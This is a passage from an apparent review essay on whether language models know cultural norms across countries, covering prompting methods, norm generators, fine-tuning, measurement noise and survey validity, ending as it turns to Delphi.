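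| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.261, +0.073 | 0.209, +0.019 | 0.238, +0.075 | 0.255, +0.034 |

The models' answers shift much more than they improve. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models and tied for best for Claude. It reduced the gap between the models' answers and real opinion by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but by only 6% for Claude.

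That distance could not have fallen to zero, because a model gave one answer to each question, while people in any country give many. If respondents split evenly between four ordered options, even the best single answer is 0.33 away from them. The distances in this test ranged from 0.27 to 0.37, so much of the remaining distance may reflect disagreement among people rather than model errors.

The prompt closest to ordinary use, "I am from Jordan", had little effect. This may not be a failure, since a user who mentions her country hasn't asked for its average opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adjust its answers in such cases.

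Some of the gains from prompting may reflect stereotypes rather than knowledge of real opinion. They were largest on religion, and when the models had to predict, answers for Jordan improved the most for three of the four. A stereotype could produce this improvement, because Jordanians are much more religious than the models' default answers suggest. On questions with less obvious answers, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also expected Argentinians and Colombians to be more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less so.

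The models had the most trouble with countries close to their defaults. GPT-5.4's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States improved only slightly, and Qwen's became less accurate for all three. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models have a coarse but useful picture of many countries. Naming a country seems to move answers towards a stereotype, which helps when the stereotype is more accurate than the default.

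Two details of the test affect the scores. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, and it refused most often in Arabic, where its gains were above its average. Every prompt also told the model, if unsure, to pick the option that "best matches your view", even when the task was to predict someone else's. This may have made the predictions worse.

### Writing in the local language

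Most people who write in Turkish live in Turkey, so a Turkish prompt might lead a model to answer more like a Turk. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared this method with naming a nationality in the prompt. They asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages, with each language standing for one country. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire for comparing cultures. Native speakers corrected the translations.

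The study's preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), reports how well the models' answers correlated with people's across the countries, on average:

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, answering as a person of that nationality | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, answering as a person of that nationality | 0.44 | 0.53 |

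Naming the nationality helped more than using the local language, and doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. This is surprising because the local-language prompts had an advantage on the World Values Survey, where they used the same official translations that people had answered. In German, for example, the item on "casual sex" refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, so a model that read the English version was judging something slightly different from what Germans had judged.

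Changing only the prompt's language made the models' answers to the Hofstede questions vary more between countries than naming the nationality in an English prompt did (a coefficient of variation of 0.21 against 0.15). But those answers correlated far less with people's answers, so most of the variation from language had little to do with how the countries really differ.

Even the best prompt left the default largely in place. When the models answered World Values Survey questions in English as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.67 with Germans'. When they answered as Brazilians, the correlations were 0.40 with Brazilians' answers and 0.76 with Germans'. A model with these results can still rank countries fairly well on a question if it moves its answer in the right direction for each country but not far enough. Some replies were crude stereotypes. Gemini,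 answering as a Dutch person, wrote of dreaming of leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields, and Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. In the GSEN comparison described earlier, local-language prompts improved the accuracy of somewhat newer models only slightly. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale likewise argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can communicate in a language without representing the culture of its speakers.

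### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

When a Chinese prompt changes a model's verdict, the cause could be how the model reads the Chinese story or how it reasons in Chinese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separated these causes by also testing mixed cases, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese.

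The researchers used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, and nine models completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the reasoning language changed the share of people a model judged to be in the wrong by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while switching the story language changed it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

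Changing the language of reasoning therefore affected a model's overall harshness about twice as much as changing the story's language, but it did not reverse twice as many verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes reversed similar numbers of verdicts for most models. On the Chinese dilemmas, four of the nine models reversed their verdicts more often when the story's language changed. Presumably the reversals caused by the story's language went in both directions and largely cancelled out, while those caused by the language of reasoning tended to go one way.

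Most of the 13 models tested judged people more leniently when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, which probably made the models less accurate. The average model already blamed the person in only 30% of the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 50% in the human labels. The 50% is a rough standard, because the researchers derived it from the answer key of a multiple-choice test and not from a poll of Chinese people.

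The models also did not seem to adopt different moral priorities in Chinese. The researchers measured how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same in all four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The paper nevertheless concludes that the language of reasoning activates "genuinely different moral frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with this result.

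The leniency may have other explanations. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, so the models may have considered the case less thoroughly. The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, so the model may have been responding to an implied nationality as well as to the language.

### Supplying the relevant norm

Another option is to give the model the relevant norms. In *NORMCRAFT*, a second model, called the "norm generator," reads the request and lists the norms that apply, such as the one about suitable clothing in the earlier sunscreen example. The model that answers the user then uses this list and needs no new training itself.

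The researchers trained the generator on 1,290 scenarios based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For many of the norms, the training data included one scenario in which somebody is about to act, one in which the person follows the norm and one in which the person breaks it. The correct output was the same norm each time, which should train the generator to identify the norm whether or not the character follows it.

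The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, which has a reference list of the relevant norms for each question. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which norms in each answer matched the list. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

| How Qwen3.5-4B answered | Answers with at least one matching norm | Average share of stated norms that matched |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 52% | 32% |
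| After further training of its own | 59% | 39% |
| With norms from an untrained generator | 73% | 43% |
| With norms from the trained generator | 77% | 53% |

The trained generator improved both measures by at least 12 percentage points for all 14 answering models tested. Smaller models generally gained more. None of the 14 had more than 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the results may not apply to the leading models.

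An untrained generator provided most of the gain on the first measure, so listing the norms before answering accounts for much of the benefit. Two people also scored a sample of answers to 50 of the questions. In their scores, an untrained generator shown three examples did slightly better than the trained one, though the difference could easily be chance. The training may therefore be unnecessary.

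The gains were also uneven. On requests based on CultureBank, the collection drawn from TikTok and Reddit, the share of answers that included a matching norm rose only from 81.3% to 81.6%, although the share of stated norms that matched rose from 17% to 28%. On a multiple-choice test, the largest model became slightly less accurate.

This method requires an extra model call for every request, and the researchers did not measure the added time or expense. A greater risk is that the generator produces a wrong norm. It gives no confidence estimate, and the answering model may rely too readily on the norm, as models often did in the experiment with false norms described earlier. Even a correct norm can do harm if the model treats it as an obligation. For example, a woman who asks how to dress for the beach may want to know what people expect without wanting to comply.

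### Training the model further

The methods discussed so far don't change the model that answers. Further training could in principle teach it things it never learned, so that users wouldn't need a special prompt. The important test is whether the model also improves on material it wasn't trained on.

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had small models answer a World Values Survey question about how important God is in a person's life. The models answered as 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education, and 100 answers per type were compared with the survey. For Bielik, a Polish model, the five types it matched worst were all American. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education gave the highest answer, 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the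 time when answering as them.

They then trained Bielik on how those five types of people had answered other questions, leaving out everything about religion. They used LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional parameters. The training used 1,180 examples and took less than 14 minutes on one processor.

On the question about God, Bielik's error fell for all five types, by an average of 17%. The gain thus carried over to a question outside the training data. It did not reliably carry over to other people:

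| Types of people not used in training | Became more accurate | Became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Other Americans | 6 | 6 |
| Slovaks | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 3 | 20 |

After the training, the error for Chinese people rose by an average of 50%, and the five worst matches were all older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned how certain Americans answer surveys, but that the training pushed its answers upwards for everyone. This made its answers more accurate for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, and less accurate for the Chinese, who are much less religious.

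The same method failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model that had greatly overstated how religious Chinese people are. Training on Chinese answers made its error worse for four of the five types it was supposed to help. In the paper's illustrated example, Qwen's answers about God rose even higher. Training one model on American answers and the other on Chinese answers may therefore have shifted both in the same direction. A general tendency to pick higher numbers would explain that shift about as well as any learning about culture.

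The training examples also contained only each group's most common answer, which teaches a model to ignore people in the group who answered differently. The test used only one question, so the results could be different for family life or table manners.

Further training also made models worse at some tasks in other experiments. When Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on survey answers from many countries, it got worse at predicting English speakers' norms. In the tests of *NORMCRAFT*, the answering model that was itself trained further did somewhat better on SafeWorld, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell from 94% to 84%.

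Building a model for one region doesn't avoid the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues tested models for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. The Arabic model, Jais, gave answers that moved away from real opinion when it was asked for predictions, although it is probably much smaller than the models it was compared with.

The content of the training data may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text about Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese text about Western norms. Developers who want a model to follow Japanese norms would therefore need to check which norms the training text describes, not just what language it is in.

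### Which errors each remedy reaches

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the norm, and naming the country can't fix that. The GSEN results suggest that such gaps are common, because the models compared societies poorly even though the prompts named the society and asked for a prediction, the approach that worked best for Wedgwood and colleagues. The missing knowledge has to come from training or the prompt. Where a survey has measured the norm, developers could give the model the figure. A norm generator is less help, because it may not have learned the norm either.

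In other cases the model has learned the norm but doesn't retrieve it. The best evidence comes from *NORMCRAFT*, which used Qwen3.5-4B, without further training, as the generator for itself. The share of its answers with a matching norm rose from 52% to 75%, although no other model had supplied any knowledge. The share of stated norms that matched also rose, from 32% to 47%, so the improvement didn't come only from listing more norms. Asking the model to reason in general terms before answering raised the first figure only to 58%. The model had probably learned many of the norms it left out, and needed to be asked for them directly.

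A default can also persist when the model has retrieved the right information. GPT-5.4 came closer to Jordanian opinion when it predicted what a Jordanian would say than when it answered as one, although its knowledge of Jordan was the same in both cases. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite similar research by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in which models could describe the spread of opinion in a group but didn't reproduce it when answering as its members. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* points to the same problem when models give advice. They could tell opposing cultural values apart but didn't apply them consistently, even when told which country to speak for.

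For the last two problems, users may get some of the benefit without new software. A woman in Lagos who wants advice about a family dispute could first ask the model how people around her would see it, and then ask what she should do. The first answer might still be a stereotype, but she is in a good position to notice.

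## How far can the measurements be trusted?

A small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers without making them more accurate, so a study might have produced a different result with different wording. The surveys and etiquette guides that researchers treat as the truth also have weaknesses.

### Changing how a question looks

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that studies of models' cultural values tend to make:

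- **Stability:** a model's cultural leanings stay the same when only the presentation of the questions changes.
- **Extrapolability:** a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular cultural perspective.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

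To test whether five models' answers were stable, the researchers used 180 questions that the World Values Survey or Pew had asked people in 15 countries. They reversed the numbering of the four options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or had the models reply with an option's text instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but all five models' answers shifted significantly. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring options are 0.33 apart on this scale, so a shift of 0.114 is like moving one option in the same direction on every third question.

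A model's apparent position among the countries can therefore depend on the layout of the questionnaire. People's answers also depend on the order of options. Khan and colleagues didn't measure how much people's answers to these 180 questions would have changed, so their results don't show that models are less stable than people.

### Choosing between cover letters

The researchers also looked for cultural preferences in the models' behavior. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters per dimension. The table shows how much the ratings changed when the researchers varied the set-up, with an asterisk where p was below 0.01.

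| Dimension | Comparing letters or rating each alone | 4, 5 or 6 answer options | Role given to the model | Giving reasons or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
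| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The changes of role that Khan and colleagues describe as trivial altered more than the role. The hiring manager worked for an organization "focused on improvement and progress", while the prompts for the career coach and the job applicant mentioned no such aim. A letter that stresses long-term goals might well suit that organization better, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. Asking for reasons isn't trivial either, because a model may judge differently after thinking about the letters. Changing the number of answer options should matter least, and its effects were all below 0.09. The hiring task is therefore weaker evidence of erratic preferences than its largest effects make it seem.

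### Groups of countries and imitated nationals

To test extrapolability, the researchers had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of 13 countries, out of 65. They sorted the countries into groups using all six dimensions, then again using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 as they added more, partly because a grouping based on five dimensions uses most of the same data as one based on six.

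The human data also produced near-random groupings, so the models are not at fault. Knowing how individualist a country is tells us little about its other values. A model's match with a culture on one subject is therefore not good evidence that it matches on others. In the GSEN results, too, GPT-5 ranked societies fairly well on kissing but very poorly on talking.

The steerability test compared the models' imitations of people from the 15 countries with those people's real answers. With a plain instruction, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 when software optimized the prompt using half of the human answers. Khan and colleagues conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate its people.

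The first ratio is hard to believe. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question (0.114 × √2). A ratio of 6.14 would then put the models about 0.99 away from people, at the opposite end of the scale on nearly every question. Random answers would be only about 0.4 away. A scoring mistake, such as mismatched scales, seems a more likely explanation than such extreme ignorance of the norms.

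The second ratio implies a distance of about 0.31, which is plausible. Some of that distance is unavoidable, because a model must pick one of four options while a country's average can fall between them. If the average is halfway between two options, the nearest option is 0.17 away, as far as a typical foreign country. The plain instruction also told the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which invites caricature.

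Khan and colleagues show that one design choice can create a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences among 11 countries when they offered four options without a neutral one. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced choices could still matter if a system had to choose, but they are poor evidence that the model holds a settled ranking of nationalities. Khan and colleagues recommend that studies register their methods in advance, as Eriksson and colleagues did for their main tests.

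### Noise and signal

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of a model's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is noise. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models, most of them small, in 30 wordings. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with three tones. A friendly prompt asked for the model's honest thoughts, for instance, while a combative one demanded a direct and decisive answer. The researchers also repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

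noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

When Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, the standard deviation of the answers was 1.62 when the same prompt was repeated (σ_seed) and 1.52 across the 30 wordings (σ_prompt). The standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers (σ_culture) was 1.90. The ratio (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture is 1.65, so the combined noise from repetition and wording is larger than the variation between the models' averages.

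The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers to calculate it. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so adding them in full overstates their combined effect and makes the ratio a cautious measure. The usual alternative is to square the two amounts of noise, add them and take the square root. This gives 1.17 for Gemma2-2B and, across the paper's full results, leaves a little under a third of the pairs above 1, compared with 42% under the original formula.

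Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini was above 1 on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was above 1 on only one, but when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it answered 25 of the other 29 wordings differently from the first.

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. Mistral's large shift may come partly from missing answers, since it gave usable replies to only 18 of the 30 wordings on God and on abortion. Two other models refused so many questions that the researchers couldn't place them on the map. One of them, AceGPT, which was built for Arabic speakers, gave no usable answer about national pride in any of the 30 wordings.

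Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question was 1.45. With the survey's wording, it was 0.95.

### A lean that every model shares

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, so the ratio gets worse as the models become more alike. It doesn't directly measure the gap between models and people. Suppose the average person answers 5 on a question, while the models' averages are all close to 8.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between models. If the noise is 1, the ratio is 2. A researcher couldn't reliably tell the models apart, but every model would clearly differ from the average person.

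A high ratio therefore doesn't rule out a lean that all models share, and Nguyen and Ahmad found one. All ten models that they could place fell on the self-expressive half of the map. Their horizontal positions in the neutral tone ranged from 0.88 for Gemma2-2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. Someone who gave the average answer to every question would be at 0.38. The friendly and combative tones moved the models further in the same direction on average, so the neutral tone didn't cause the lean.

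The noise does undermine claims such as "this model is closest to Finland". GPT-4o's position was close to the average that Tao and colleagues had found for earlier GPT models, but a study that used a different tone in its prompts might have found other countries closest to it. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise found that the consistency of a model's answers affected its apparent cultural match more than the language of the prompt did.

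Nguyen and Ahmad think the models' shared lean comes partly from the test, which asked ten questions, all in English, and told the models to answer as human beings. The results can't separate the test's effect from any effect of the training text.

### Is a country a culture?

A model's stable answers are only useful if the human answers they are compared with are a good standard. Most studies use country averages, but Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, question whether countries are the right unit. They pooled 558 studies based on Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. They suggest that occupation and social class may distinguish cultures better than borders do. Borders can be drawn for reasons unrelated to culture, as when Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies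 for administrative convenience.

With 80% of the variation inside countries, the standard deviation between country averages is about half the standard deviation between people in the same country. If two countries' averages are one between-country standard deviation apart and values follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other only about 64% of the time.

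In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the use of nations, arguing that culture is collective by definition and that averaging removes individual noise to reveal a nation's central tendencies. The averages can be precise. The latest World Values Survey has over 1,000 respondents per country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). With the same 80% figure, the chance error in the average of a random sample that size is only about 6% of the standard deviation between countries.

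Both sides can be right, because a country average may describe the country accurately but be a poor guess about the person typing. But a social norm is a shared expectation, so an average describes one only if people roughly agree, which Akaliyski and colleagues' argument doesn't show. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely measured this agreement. Taras and colleagues' figure can't substitute for that measurement, because it concerns broad values, on which people may disagree more than they do about singing in a library.

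Test questions can represent countries even more crudely than surveys do. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes one test for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. It also criticizes the Cultural Atlas for assigning norms to whole countries.

A model can also score well for a country by giving average answers, without knowing that country's values. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. They appeared to match India best, but only because Indian values are close to the global average.

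### Who answered, in which language and when

The GSEN's participants were mostly students, whom local teams recruited through email, social media and survey organizations. Some societies' averages come from very few ratings, and at least one comes from a single person. Dropping every average based on fewer than 20 ratings hardly changed the models' results.

Bias in the samples is harder to rule out. Eriksson and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 0.90 for the cross-cultural correlation by dividing each society's participants into two halves and comparing them. This method allows only for chance, because both halves came from the same pool of volunteers and read the same translation. If a Turkish phrase sounded ruder than the English original, it would have lowered the ratings in both halves, and the difference between the halves would not have shown it. The real ceiling is probably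 below 0.90.

It is uncertain how much lower, but the values that the researchers could check against representative surveys give a rough idea. The weakest correlation between the two sources was 0.73. Suppose the survey's everyday norms also correlated with the true national norms at only 0.73. Assuming Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors are unrelated to the survey's, its correlation of 0.33 would then correspond to about 0.45 with the true national norms (0.33 / 0.73), which is still not good.

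Translation affects the larger surveys too. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, which leaves out many smaller groups. It reuses old translations where it can, so that answers stay comparable over time. Johnson put off a multilingual version of her test of language models because translation, especially by machine, might change the meaning of delicate questions.

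Old data is less of a problem for etiquette than for politics or religion, because most everyday norms have barely changed in twenty years. But Pew's morality survey dates from 2013, so a model trained on recent text could describe a country's current views correctly and still be marked wrong.

Etiquette guides avoid sampling problems but present each custom as a rule for visitors. Rao and colleagues asked students about NormAd stories from their own countries, and the students mostly agreed with the guide, which is a little evidence that residents do too. However, the students had also seen the value behind each rule, and they came from only three of the 75 countries. For most of the others, a high score shows that a model agrees with the guide, but perhaps not with the people who live there.

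### Have the models seen the answers?

The World Values Survey's data are public, as *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) notes, so models may have been trained on the tables or on articles about them. The same is true of the Cultural Atlas. A model could then score well by recalling published results. Strimling and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, although their American ratings date from January 2023, more than two years before they tested the first model.

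A model that remembers a survey can still give users correct answers about the norms in that survey. But researchers may wrongly take its score as a sign of how it would do on the many norms that nobody has surveyed. Learning from an etiquette guide is a different case, since people learn foreign customs that way too.

Training on a survey's published answers can inflate a model's score, but it can hardly explain a low one. The GSEN's results appeared in 2025, before the release of three of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested. If the models had memorized those averages, they would have ranked the societies far better than they did. Claude 3 Opus's correlation of 0.90 on the World Values Survey, however, could partly reflect memorization. Researchers could check this by collecting ratings of new scenarios and testing models before publishing the ratings.

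### Asking for a prediction or an opinion

Researchers can measure the error caused by a question's wording when a model predicts people's answers, but not when it answers for itself. For example, a model might rate the importance of God in its life as 4 under one wording and 8 under another. Researchers can't correct either rating, because the model has no life for the question to be about, and there may be no settled opinion behind the ratings. If the two wordings instead lead the model to predict averages of 4 and 8 for Jordanians, at least one prediction is wrong, and a survey can show which is closer. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging the predictions from different wordings.

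Predictions also seem to depend less on wording, though the evidence is limited. Eriksson and colleagues accidentally left out a space between two words in all their main prompts. When they restored it for 26 societies, no model's cross-cultural correlation moved by more than 0.02 compared with similar batches of earlier answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) rephrased several tasks in five ways. Scores on a questionnaire about the models' values varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios and 1.7% when the model had to adopt a given value. This suggests that answers to vague questions about a model's own values are especially sensitive to wording, although neither of the other two tasks involves prediction and the percentages come from different scales.

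Refusals are also a smaller problem. GPT-5 declined 195 of its 82,935 requests in the GSEN comparison, and the other three models declined none. But Gemini gave many unusable answers in the test by Wedgwood and colleagues.

A model's overall accuracy can stay stable while its estimates for individual societies change. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its accuracy barely changed, but its new estimates correlated at only 0.73 with its old ones across societies. The real averages for the two groups were almost identical, so GPT-5 changed the societies' relative positions far more than the change of group justified.

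A model's predictions of survey answers are fully exposed to faults in the surveys and to leaked answers. They also don't show the model's defaults, because a model can predict Jordanian opinion correctly and still give a Jordanian advice that ignores it. Replies to realistic requests are better evidence of those defaults than a questionnaire about the model's own values.

### Which findings hold up

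The table runs roughly from the most secure findings to the least.

| Finding | Main objection | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Models understate how much everyday norms differ between societies | Biased samples and translations may exaggerate the real differences | Very well |
| Models judge fairly accurately which behaviours a society finds more acceptable | Models may have seen survey results, and much of the pattern is common to all societies | Well |
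| Models are poor at ranking societies on most everyday norms | The surveys may rank some societies wrongly | Well, though the exact correlation is uncertain |
| Default answers lean towards self-expression values | English questions ask the model to answer as a human being | The direction well, the distance poorly |
| Models often miss a norm hidden in a request | The traps were deliberately hard and another model judged the replies | Fairly well for models up to 2025, but the rate is uncertain |
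| Models know Western norms better than others | Ratings in Western societies are more widely spread, which flatters the models | Doubtful for everyday norms |
| One model is closer than another to a given country's values | Tone and layout can move a model past many countries | Poorly |
| One model's moral choices are more human than another's | Studies with different wording reached opposite results for the same model | Poorly |

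The first finding is secure because the survey would have to be very wrong to overturn it. After correction for chance error, the standard deviation between societies was about half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey averages. Half the standard deviation is a quarter of the variance, so if the models were right about the size of the differences, about three quarters of the survey's remaining variance between societies would have to come from faults such as biased samples and bad translations. The same four models also gave similar results under three versions of the prompt.

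The claim about Western norms is harder to settle because studies measure different things. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others. Both are errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that models know the West better. A single accuracy score for all countries would also hide the fact that errors can run in opposite directions in different parts of the world.

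## Could one system fairly state norms for many populations?

A handful of chatbots already tell people in most countries what is polite. "Stating norms" can mean at least four things, and whether one system could do it fairly depends on which of them it is doing. The examples below are about phone calls at the dinner table.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporting a community's norms | Do people in Japan mind if a guest takes a call during dinner? |
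| Applying the norms within that community | My mother rang from hospital while I was eating with a Japanese family, and I answered. Was that rude? |
| Proposing a common rule for several communities | Students from 30 countries share a dining room. What should the rule on phone calls be? |
| Settling a dispute between communities | Two of those students disagree about whether one of them may keep taking calls. Who should give way? |

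The earlier sections almost entirely measure how well models report and apply norms. Good estimates would also help someone draft a common rule, since the drafter should know how much each group minds phone calls. But they don't show how to weigh one group's annoyance against another's inconvenience. The most relevant test for disputes is Bladon and Bent's, in which Qwen favoured China more heavily than would be acceptable in a mediator.

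### The argument for one system

The case for a single system has three premises: norms are largely shared, models estimate them well, and one model can adapt to each community where norms differ.

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, cite research in comparative law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and they think it may be possible to teach AI systems moral universals. The GSEN found something similar for etiquette. However, the questions people ask chatbots aren't a random sample of norms. People ask about tips, gifts and greetings, often because they suspect that the local rule differs from their own, and rarely about widely shared norms, such as not shouting at a funeral. Shared norms therefore probably make up a smaller proportion of these questions than of norms overall.

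Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, raise another difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. People absorb one dense set of rules, rather than learning a universal morality first and adding local customs later, and breaking a purely local rule feels just as wrong to them as breaking one that everybody shares. This may be why the instructions for Social Chemistry 101 included a rule about tipping cashiers without naming a country.

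Models estimate norms well within a society but are poor at ranking societies on the same behaviour. Their high scores come mostly from the pattern of norms that societies share, which is the part users least need help with.

A system adapts best when the prompt states the norm. The strongest models correctly apply nearly every relevant rule they are given, while naming a country often just moves the answer towards a stereotype. The system must also identify which community's norms apply. A student from Hyderabad who eats with Brazilian friends in Toronto belongs to several communities, and Leibo and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or where they are. Users may not want to disclose some of this information, such as their age or race.

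Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that one system could report and apply norms. The students in the dining room would still need a rule about phone calls, and a perfect table of each student's opinion doesn't contain one.

A practical argument also supports a single system, and I find it stronger than the premises. The obvious alternative is a separate model for each region, but so far the models built for Indian and Arabic-speaking users have not predicted local norms or opinions better than general-purpose ones. A village or a small religious group also could not afford to build its own model.

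### The argument against

One objection is that the errors fall unevenly. In the GSEN comparison, GPT-5 did better than nearly every respondent in one society and worse than nearly every respondent in another. A defender can reply that uneven help may still be better than none, and that more data would narrow the gap. This is a fair answer for a traveller with no other guide, but a weaker one for residents, who could ask a neighbour. Developers could at least publish accuracy for each society, so users in the badly served ones would know to be careful.

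Another objection is that models understate how much societies differ. The best reply is that anyone who is unsure about a difference should understate it. If estimates correlate with the truth at *r*, their squared error is smallest when their spread is *r* times the true spread. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation of 0.27 would justify a spread 0.27 times the true one, but its actual spread was 0.49 times. By this standard, GPT-5's estimates differed too much between societies, given how weakly they correlated with the truth.

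Compressing the differences between populations isn't in itself a mistake, but it is unfair to present a cautious guess as a description. A system that can't determine how Swedes and Ethiopians differ over reading newspapers on the bus should report that uncertainty, because a user who gets nearly the same answer for both will conclude that they agree.

Even an exact estimate can hide a minority's view. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people rate a behaviour +1.5 on the GSEN's scale of −2.5 to +2.5, and the other 100 rate it −1.5. The average is +1.2. The table shows how far different rules would be from each group's view.

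| Rule set at | Distance from the 900 | Distance from the 100 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 (the majority's view) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| +1.2 (the average) | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0 (halfway) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

A rule set at the average misses the majority's view by 0.3 and the minority's by 2.7, nine times as much. The average distance is only 0.54 because 90% of the people are in the majority. A developer who tried to minimize that figure would move the rule to +1.5, the majority's view, and ignore the minority altogether. Mean absolute error therefore doesn't protect small groups when the target is individual people's views.

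How much this matters depends on the task. A system that only reports norms can avoid the problem by saying that nine people in ten approve and one in ten strongly objects. A system that applies norms can use the minority's rule among the minority if they live or eat separately. If all 1,000 people share a dining room, some of them will have to put up with a rule they dislike, however accurate the system is.

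The last objection is that describing norms accurately doesn't give a system authority over them. Defenders can answer that a guidebook doesn't need authority over Indian table manners to describe them. That answer works only until the system starts telling people what they ought to do. Reporting and prescribing are easy to confuse, as the first system of this kind showed.

### Delphi and its critics

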